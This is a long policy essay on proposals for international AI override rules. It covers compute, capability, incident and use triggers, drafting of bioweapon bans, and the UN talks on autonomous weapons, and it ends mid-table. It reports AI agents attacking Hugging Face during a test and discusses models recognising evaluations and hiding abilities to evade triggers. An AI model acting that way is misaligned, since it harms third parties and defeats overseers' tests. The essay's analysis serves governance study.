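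Their specific requests were more modest than their warnings. Xinhua reported that Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses. Besides the ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, Amodei wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system to notify states of incidents that matter for global security.

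Altman's strongest remark was that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend), monitor it and keep it safe. As a legal rule, this would limit development itself. Somebody would have to judge the evidence, and in the reported remarks Altman did not say who.

Two other speakers had different concerns. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, suggested mandatory sharing of agents' full activity records. He thought the biggest danger was the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies or countries, and he favoured more open-source tools. An override rule that left frontier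 AI to a handful of licensed developers might increase that concentration.

### Why the United States refused

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua reported.

He refused partly on economic grounds, because he did not want to stifle something that he expected to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". He also did not believe the warnings. Earlier that month he had called the threat to human existence a "hoax", and he told the Assembly that the people predicting death by AI were the same ones who had warned about global warming, according to Roytburg. Borenstein and Peltz put his refusal in the context of the race with China, which he wants to win. He also argued that national control was enough, since the Department of Justice would keep watch on AI.

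Trump objects to limits on the discretion of the American state. He was not defending the companies' freedom to do as they like, and he would keep the state free to override American developers as it sees fit. In the post about the hoax, he wrote that his administration already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei. Roytburg notes that the administration has used such power by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalling the release of one of its models.

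Even if Trump came to believe the warnings, the economic argument and the race with China could remain reasons to refuse international rules. Both fit the earlier calculation of a leading state's interests. His disbelief in the danger may be easier to change, since an incident that harmed many Americans would be hard to call a hoax. But a government that took the risk seriously might still prefer to handle it alone.

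### The American–Chinese channel for AI incidents

Days after that speech, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington, and their governments agreed on the channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ slightly. The White House said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, had agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents", and would next exchange views by November 2026. The Chinese government used the terms "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" and said the next exchange would be in November.

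Both texts refer to AI in general. The American text has "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it, so the wording does not mean that the two countries have a special arrangement for superintelligence in the usual sense.

The quoted passages do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or require either government to report anything. Before the summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of a narrower "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. If the channel had existed in July, the published wording would not have required the American government to tell the Chinese government about the attack on Hugging Face.

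The summit produced a more concrete agreement on trade than on AI. The White House said that China had agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The AI arrangement contains no promise that can be checked as readily as coal deliveries.

The arrangement between Washington and Beijing could still be useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments should make a habit of talking before a crisis begins. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid from American servers, a quick message might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. That would reduce the danger of war, but both governments would remain as free as before to develop such agents. The arrangement does almost nothing to override either government,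 but it is the only one of the autumn's new arrangements that includes both of the leading AI powers.

### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies supported the Paris Declaration of 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had also supported the Call for Control. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta were not among them, and neither was any Chinese developer.

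The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, according to the text on Government.nl. Governments offered whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, but they agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

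The declaration cites the Call for Control approvingly but leaves out its most ambitious idea, an international institution and a meeting of states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Seven weeks earlier, 22 leaders had asked UN members to explore an institution. The declaration's signatories, a smaller group, instead saw value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information about incidents would help.

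The declaration is a diplomatic statement, with no procedure for ratification, no penalties and no means of settling disputes. A signatory that broke its commitments would risk embarrassment, and perhaps legal trouble at home if it had also broken domestic law.

The firmest promise in the text is to comply strictly, throughout a model's life, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. A developer's obligations therefore depend on its national regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in the United States, whose government did not sign.

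## What event or measurement would set the rule off?

Every override rule needs a trigger. The main candidates are the amount of computation used in training, a model's demonstrated capabilities, a serious incident, and a forbidden use. A regulator can work out the computation before training starts, but capabilities can be tested only once a model exists, and incidents and forbidden uses mostly come later still. An earlier trigger leaves more time to act but gives weaker evidence of danger. The Call for Control would have states meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but it does not say where the threshold lies or how anyone would know whether a model had crossed it.

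### Counting the computation

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it chooses in advance. For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that researchers usually write as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and the training program performs about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

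6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An inspector who distrusts the developer's figures can estimate the computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half its top speed, one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about 24 days to train this model. The developer has the best data, but the owner of the data centre, often another company, also knows how many chips ran and for how long.

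The total is approximate, because the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model whose true figure was slightly over 10²⁵. Developers must count the computation used to generate private training data, including samples they threw away. They need not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one. That technique, called distillation, can take very little computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its parent's abilities with 3% of the computation.

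### What each level sets off

The EU's AI Act and the MIRI draft both use compute thresholds, for very different purposes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft | The developer must report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | Models that generate language, images or video normally count as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright |
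| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Ban on training |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft |

The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, and could then sell the model in Europe if it met its other duties. Under the MIRI draft, the same training run would be ten times over the ceiling and illegal from the start.

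The EU figure also creates only a presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above the threshold may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission may impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its abilities do match them. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Crossing 10²⁵ does not by itself trigger any of these measures.

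Miotti's 2023 draft also banned training above 10²⁴ and called for regulation from 10²¹. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposals whose bans begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by the time it appeared in February, so a ban at 10²⁷ might not have stopped any of them. The thresholds vary a thousandfold partly because drafters disagree about how cautious to be, and partly because they don't know how much training produces a dangerous model. The MIRI draft says that nobody knows this, and sets its ceiling low for that reason.

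The thresholds use different units of computation. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit operations, which are less precise and take up less of a chip's capacity. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A treaty would need to settle how to count operations, since developers can choose the precision at which they train.

### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

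A fixed threshold covers less and less as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after four years a model as capable as today's 10²⁵ model would need only

10²⁵ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁵ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is barely above the EU's lower level. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could train such a model with the inspectors' approval.

The MIRI draft takes its threefold rate from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three later estimates of roughly three to four times a year. Others are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models that took different tests on a single scale of ability, then calculates how much less computation newer models need for the same score. Its central estimate is sixfold a year. That figure depends on how much a model gains from extra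 computation alone, and measuring this gain in three generations of Meta's Llama models produced rates from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

MIRI's own view has changed considerably. A month after its draft treaty, it published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation from 2023 to 2025. The computation needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

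| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | What 10²⁵ becomes after four years | Time until the same ability fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | MIRI draft | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 10²¹ | 1 year |
| 20× | MIRI, later estimate | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 9 months |

At the tenfold rate, the four-year figure is less than a day's work for the 16-chip clusters that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

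These rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The older threefold figure covers only the initial stage of training. MIRI's later figure includes the further training that developers now rely on heavily, and it tracks the cheapest models. The cheapest way to reach a dangerous ability matters more for a threshold than the average way, so the higher rates are probably the better guide to the next year or two.

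The table is a poor guide to the fourth year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run and come mostly from two changes, chiefly the switch to the transformer design. For very small runs, a decade of progress may have cut the computing needed by a factor of only about 20, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000. Savings may therefore be lower for small models than for the large ones on which they were measured, so the smallest numbers in the table are probably too small. Even so, threefold a year is near the bottom of current estimates, and anyone who relied on it could underestimate progress. Miotti's draft would have states review the threshold once a year, but at Epoch AI's rate they would need to divide it by ten at each review.

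Lowering the threshold would bring in more harmless projects and would not address abilities that a model gains after its main training. A developer can get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, or by having it try many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability otherwise requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴, and finds that no existing threshold imposes any duty based on the computation used to run a model. Fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) typically uses less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The EU guidelines generally treat whoever modifies a model as its new provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original computation.

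Compute is still the only one of the four triggers that can stop a dangerous model from being built. The MIRI draft therefore relies on it, despite favoring limits on what models can do.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, not on a proxy for it. Evaluators set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or planning a laboratory procedure, and compare the results with a written description of a dangerous ability. They can test during or after training, but by then a dangerous model may already exist, and someone could steal it or its developer could use it internally. The developer normally holds the model and the results, and decides how much outsiders see.

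The most detailed thresholds are the ones companies have set for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels in each of three areas, roughly as follows.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to create a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
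| Cyberattack | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High finding in biology requires OpenAI to secure the model against theft and to add safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. A High finding for cyberattacks leads to similar requirements. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need.

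OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High. A treaty rule that applies when nobody can rule out a dangerous ability will take effect much sooner than one that requires proof of it, and whoever decides that the trigger has been met will find that decision much easier to justify.

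In 2025 Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic has promised since February 2026 to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it acknowledges that it is increasingly unsure how to measure such thresholds, particularly in biology. Even if a model correctly answers every written question about a virus, evaluators still won't know whether it could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

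Results also depend on how hard the evaluators try. A model that fails a task in an hour might succeed in a week, or with better software tools, so a failure shows only that the model did not do the task under the conditions tested.

Models can often tell that they are taking a test, too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison and 50% for guessing. There is little reason to expect newer models to be worse at this. The experiment did not look at whether models deliberately fail the tests they recognise. But a model with a reason to hide an ability would know when to hide it, and the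 trigger would then fail for the systems that most needed stopping.

### Waiting for an incident

An incident trigger is set off by something that has already happened, such as a death, a cyberattack or an escape from a test environment. It requires no prediction, and a developer will find it hard to argue that its model is incapable of something it has already done. OpenAI's agents would have set off a well-drafted trigger of this kind in July 2026, regardless of their training compute or test scores.

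The European Commission says developers of the most advanced models sold in the EU must already document serious incidents and report them to its AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This definition works well for accidents in hospitals or power stations but less well for loss of control. If AI agents broke out of a laboratory and did little damage, the incident might not count, even though it was the warning regulators needed. An override rule would have to cover near misses and define what counts as one.

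The developer is usually the first to know of an incident, and sometimes the only one. If reporting it leads to a halt, the developer has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a company expects a halt to cost it €100 million and thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught if it hides an incident. If it cares only about money, it will report only when the penalty for hiding exceeds €1 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, so that company would do better to stay silent. Possible damage to its reputation or an employee willing to talk might change the calculation. A treaty could also weaken the incentive to hide incidents by attaching no consequences to the report itself and ordering a halt only when the facts called for one.

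Speed matters more here than with the other triggers, since the harm may already be spreading. The emergency plans in Miotti's draft would include stopping a training run and cutting off customers' online access to a model. Cutting off access would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

The weakness of a rule triggered by an incident is that somebody has to be hurt, or nearly hurt, before it applies. That may be tolerable for harms that start small and give warning, but the first incident might be the catastrophe in the case of an engineered pandemic.

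### Acting on a forbidden use

The last kind of trigger is a person, company or government doing something with AI that the rule forbids. This trigger requires evidence of the act rather than a measurement of the model, so the rule applies equally to large and small models, and algorithmic progress does not weaken it. Whether the ban covers a particular act depends on how precisely the drafters have defined what is forbidden.

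The rule would be set off only when somebody uses an AI system dangerously or is caught preparing to. Who holds the evidence depends on where the model runs. If a man asks an online chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus, the company running it has a record of the conversation and can report him. If he downloads a model and runs it on his own computer, only he has the record. A government that gave an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons would hold all the evidence itself and classify it.

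A use trigger is therefore most reliable for things people do in public or through a company's servers, and least reliable for secret military uses. There is also no use to measure when an AI system acts without a user.

### The cost of a wrong alarm

Any trigger will sometimes halt a harmless system and sometimes miss a dangerous one. Suppose a needless halt costs F, a missed danger costs M, and the probability that a system is dangerous is p. Letting it continue has an expected cost of pM, and halting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Halting is the cheaper choice when

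p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a needless halt, halting any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous reduces expected harm.

Now suppose that 1 system in 100 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also gives a false alarm for 5% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
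|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. The test is fairly good, but harmless systems are so much more common that the small share it flags by mistake outnumbers the dangerous systems it catches.

A halt can be justified even when the alarm is probably false. With a 15% chance of danger, a halt is justified if a missed danger would cost more than 5.5 times as much as a needless halt. If stopping a model cost its developer and customers €1 billion, the possible disaster would have to cost more than €5.5 billion to justify the halt, and a serious pandemic would easily exceed that.

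Of the 9,415 systems that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 0.1%. If missing a dangerous system is more than about 940 times as bad as halting a safe one, it is better to halt all the systems that pass too, and the test makes no difference to the decision. Someone who believes that a single mistake could end humanity will put the ratio far above 940. This may be why the MIRI draft bans large training runs instead of waiting for models to fail a test.

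The developers who have to stop will see the halt differently, since about 85 of every 100 have built something harmless. Each knows its own system better than the inspectors do and has good reason to think it is one of the 85. Each also bears much of the cost of the halt, though everyone benefits from avoiding a disaster. If a foreign rival passes the same test, the halted developer's government may suspect that the test was rigged.

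Developers can also fairly dispute the figure of 1 dangerous system in 100, because nobody has a record from which to calculate it. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2% of alarms would be right, and an alarm would justify a halt only if missing a danger were at least about 55 times as harmful as halting needlessly.

A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Running it on the 585 systems, with the same error rates, would leave about 106 alarms, 81 of them correct. The first halt could then be short, which would make a false alarm less disruptive. But the mistakes would probably be related, because a model that detected one test would be likely to detect the other.

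Regulators could also use compute to decide which models to test, as the EU does. If 1 in 10 models above the compute threshold were dangerous, two thirds of the models the test flagged would be dangerous. But regulators would not test models below the threshold, and as algorithms improve, more of the dangerous models will fall below it.

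## Can a dangerous use be defined precisely enough to forbid it?

Enforcing a ban on a dangerous use of AI requires first deciding which acts it covers, whereas an inspector can measure computation without knowing what a model is for. Lawyers distinguish between precise rules and broad standards. A precise rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, defines what is forbidden in advance. A broad standard, such as a duty to drive safely, leaves more of that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards.

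A driver can check the dashboard to see whether she is obeying a speed limit of 100 km/h, but that limit allows 99 on ice, forbids 101 on an empty road to the hospital, and must be revised when cars or roads change. A duty to drive safely covers icy roads and vehicles not yet invented, but a driver and a police officer may disagree in good faith about what it requires. Within a country, courts settle such disagreements, and their decisions gradually make the standard clearer. Between states there is often no court that can do this, so each state tends to interpret a vague duty in its own favour.

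The EU's AI Act contains both a precise rule and a vague one. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is precise, but it is becoming less effective as algorithms improve. Its ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm could last for decades, but lawyers could disagree for just as long about which harms are significant.

### One red line in three versions

Suppose negotiators want to forbid AI help in making biological weapons, as Amodei proposed to the Security Council. They might consider these drafts.

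| Draft | Wording |
|---|---|
| List | No AI system may give anyone instructions for growing, modifying or spreading a pathogen or toxin on the attached list. |
| Standard | No one may develop, supply or use an AI system that gives substantial help in making biological weapons. |
| Purpose | No one may use an AI system to make or modify a pathogen or toxin except for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes, or supply a system to anyone they have good reason to think will break this rule. |

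A vaccine laboratory might want an AI system to help it grow poliovirus more efficiently, because it makes its vaccine from killed virus. The purpose draft allows this, but the list draft forbids it if polio is on the list. Negotiators could exempt licensed laboratories, but then somebody would have to run the licensing. The laboratory itself probably complies with the standard draft, since it makes no weapon. The AI system's supplier is at greater risk of violating that draft, because a system that raises the yield of one virus might give substantial help to someone growing another. A cautious supplier might therefore withdraw the product.

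The results are different for a general chatbot with millions of users. Under the list draft, the company knows exactly what to block, and an auditor could check by asking the chatbot about the listed pathogens. But someone who asked about a newly engineered virus would get an answer, because it wouldn't be on the list. The standard draft covers the new virus, but the company has to guess how much help is substantial. Explaining how to sterilise glassware presumably isn't, and correcting a failed experiment step by step presumably is, but a great deal of ordinary biology teaching falls in between. The purpose draft depends on the user's intent, which the company cannot see. It would catch a user who announced his plan, but a competent attacker would say he was working on a vaccine.

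The hardest case is a state biodefence programme that modifies a pathogen to find out whether existing vaccines would still work against it. The list draft would forbid this work, so governments that do it would refuse to sign or insist on an exemption, which a weapons programme could then use as cover. Under the standard draft, a government could say that it is not making a weapon, and under the purpose draft, that its purpose is protective. Both statements may be true, but the same experiments would also be useful to an attacker. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids pathogens and toxins by purpose, much as the purpose draft would, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme while belonging to it. Inspectors might have stopped that programme, but better wording would not have.

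The list draft therefore works best for the chatbot and the purpose draft for the laboratory. A treaty could use both.

### Forbidding by purpose and updating the lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by both substance and purpose. Some chemicals have peaceful as well as military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Under the convention's "general purpose criterion", every toxic chemical and its ingredients count as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided that the types and quantities match those purposes. An ink factory may therefore keep tonnes of thiodiglycol, but an army would struggle to justify the same stock.

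The convention also has three lists of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit but do not limit the ban. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent, which was on none of the lists. The convention's broad ban already made this use illegal because of its purpose, but member states did not add Novichok agents to the strictest list until 2019, more than a year later.

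An AI treaty could copy this structure. The ban on helping to make biological weapons would be permanent, while a technical body would update an annex listing pathogens that chatbots must refuse to discuss in detail, or tests that models must pass, so states would not have to renegotiate the treaty each time the technology changed.

Purpose is harder to infer for AI than for chemicals. An inspector who finds ten tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient can infer something about the owner's intentions from the amount. A model's file is identical whether its owner designs vaccines or weapons, and one copy can be used for both. Records of what users asked are the nearest equivalent evidence, but inspectors can't get them when people run models on their own computers. Lists of models would also go out of date faster than lists of chemicals, because a developer can alter a listed model in a day, whereas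 sarin has the same formula as it had in 1938.

A ban based on purpose would also seldom apply to development, because the maker of a general-purpose model rarely intends harm. In July 2026 OpenAI intended to run a test, but its agents attacked Hugging Face. A rule for such cases has to describe what a system can do or has done, regardless of intent.

### Defining superintelligence

Those who want to ban superintelligence believe it would be dangerous whatever its makers wanted, so they define it by ability. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, describes artificial superintelligence as a system that could pursue broad goals by itself for long periods and match or exceed people at most mental tasks. Such a system might also be able to change itself in ways that escaped human control.

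All of these are standards. Whether a system matches people at "most" tasks depends on how someone divides up and counts the tasks, and a developer whose model outperformed every mathematician could argue that it still couldn't run a shop well. Almost any system that writes software might be able to change itself. The vagueness does limited harm in this bill, because companies' duties depend on a compute threshold and officials mainly use the definition to decide what to prepare for. If a law used the same words to criminalize development, a company could not know whether its next model was legal.

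The MIRI draft avoids this uncertainty for training runs by setting compute limits, but it has no numerical threshold for its ban on research that advances towards superintelligence. For example, a hospital group that halved the cost of training a model to read X-rays might well have halved the cost of training other models too. Officials would have to decide whether the ban covered that work, which would give them the kind of discretion that the compute limits remove for training runs.

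### The long talks on autonomous weapons

States have been trying for more than a decade to write a limit on one military use of AI, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator. Their talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they added a ban on lasers designed to blind people. The newest protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

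In 2016 the CCW's parties set up a group of governmental experts to continue work on the subject. In 2021 they told the group to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, so the experts could draft for three years without settling whether their text would be binding.

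They had several proposals to consider. By 2023, Argentina, Nigeria, the Philippines and eleven others had submitted a complete draft protocol. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes it and a compilation of competing definitions. The following year, Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and others offered draft articles based on existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists these articles and a separate text from Pakistan.

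### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the proposals in a single draft that he revised after each session. The version of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

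The first tier bans using systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or for some other reason can never be used lawfully. It also bans using a system when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. These bans add little, because humanitarian law already forbids using such weapons. A government that believes its drones are lawful could accept all of these bans and continue using its drones as before.

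Most of the new content is in the second tier. States should limit the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. They should also prevent a system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and make sure that someone can switch it off in time or that it can disable itself. These provisions all use "should", and the limits have no numbers, so a commander could comply by limiting a swarm to 500 attacks over a week.

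Numbers would make these limits clearer, but it is hard to see which numbers would suit every weapon. A ship's missile defences may need to fire many times a minute at objects that contain no people, while a drone over a city could do terrible harm with one attack. The vaccine laboratory and the chatbot raise the same difficulty, and the drafters dealt with it by choosing a standard.

### What counts as human control

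That standard is human control. Campaigners and the Red Cross want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025 the experts disagreed about what that meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). In the spring of 2026 the American delegation opposed the word "control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

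Suppose one officer approves each target on a screen but has only ten seconds for each, and so may not understand any of the decisions. Another studies an area for a day, then releases a drone to attack any tank it finds there for the next six hours. This officer understands the operation but does not choose the targets. Reasonable people could disagree about which officer has meaningful control, and a government could approve of both under a "context-appropriate" standard.

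Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that one delegation at a January 2026 consultation wanted to ban systems that do not allow human control. That would have moved human control from the second tier to the first and made it a condition of having the weapon. The ban would also have depended heavily on the meaning of human control, which states understood differently.

### The definition of September 2026

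The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Its definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without a human operator intervening.

Before the definition was adopted, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The Chemical Weapons Convention made the opposite choice, but this one is reasonable because a government could describe almost any weapon's purpose as defensive. The chair also distinguished between targets that people have chosen and a category within which the system chooses. A missile that an officer sends against one particular column of tanks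 seems to fall outside the definition, while a drone that will attack any tank it finds falls inside it.

The definition is less precise than earlier drafts. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that those drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which tied them to the working of the weapon. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. It is less clear whether the new wording excludes the station. Modern armies also connect sensors, software and weapons in networks where different parts may find, check and attack each target. Sari argues that it would not always be possible to say in advance which combination was the autonomous weapon. Equipment that might contribute to an attack could then need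 the legal review that some states must give new weapons.

Some of the report's other wording became weaker in the final week. The chair removed a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria noted that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing. In the December draft, it said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Deleting it removed a limit on development and left a text mainly about use.

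Agreement came more easily because the text was not binding. Portugal told the meeting that states had room for flexibility because they were not negotiating a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and that its references to control did not require a person to direct a weapon constantly. Turkey also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. So the September definition is evidence that 128 states can agree on how to describe an autonomous weapon, but weaker evidence that they would accept that description as the definition of what a ban covers.

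### How many states wanted binding rules

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the chair's text in September 2025. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that the number passed 70 during the experts' session in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) said that 66 of those states belonged to the CCW.

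The largest figure is the 163 countries that voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October 2026 for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", Løvold reported. Nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. But a country could vote for negotiations on an instrument and still prefer voluntary guidelines. The best count of support for binding rules is 98 states, from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during the CCW's Review Conference in November. Even that count includes states that were only open to negotiating such rules, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

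The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed finishing one by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation a year for two years.

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can stop a proposal. If each had a 99% chance of accepting a text, and they decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be

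0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

States influence one another, and a small state may not want to object alone, so the true odds for an uncontroversial text are probably better than that. But this text already had determined opponents. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel among the large arms producers that opposed binding rules.

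### What happened in the last two days

Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) that Russia held up the opening in a dispute over observers' rights. Early in the week, a clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and describes how the group's proposed task shrank.

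| Time | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
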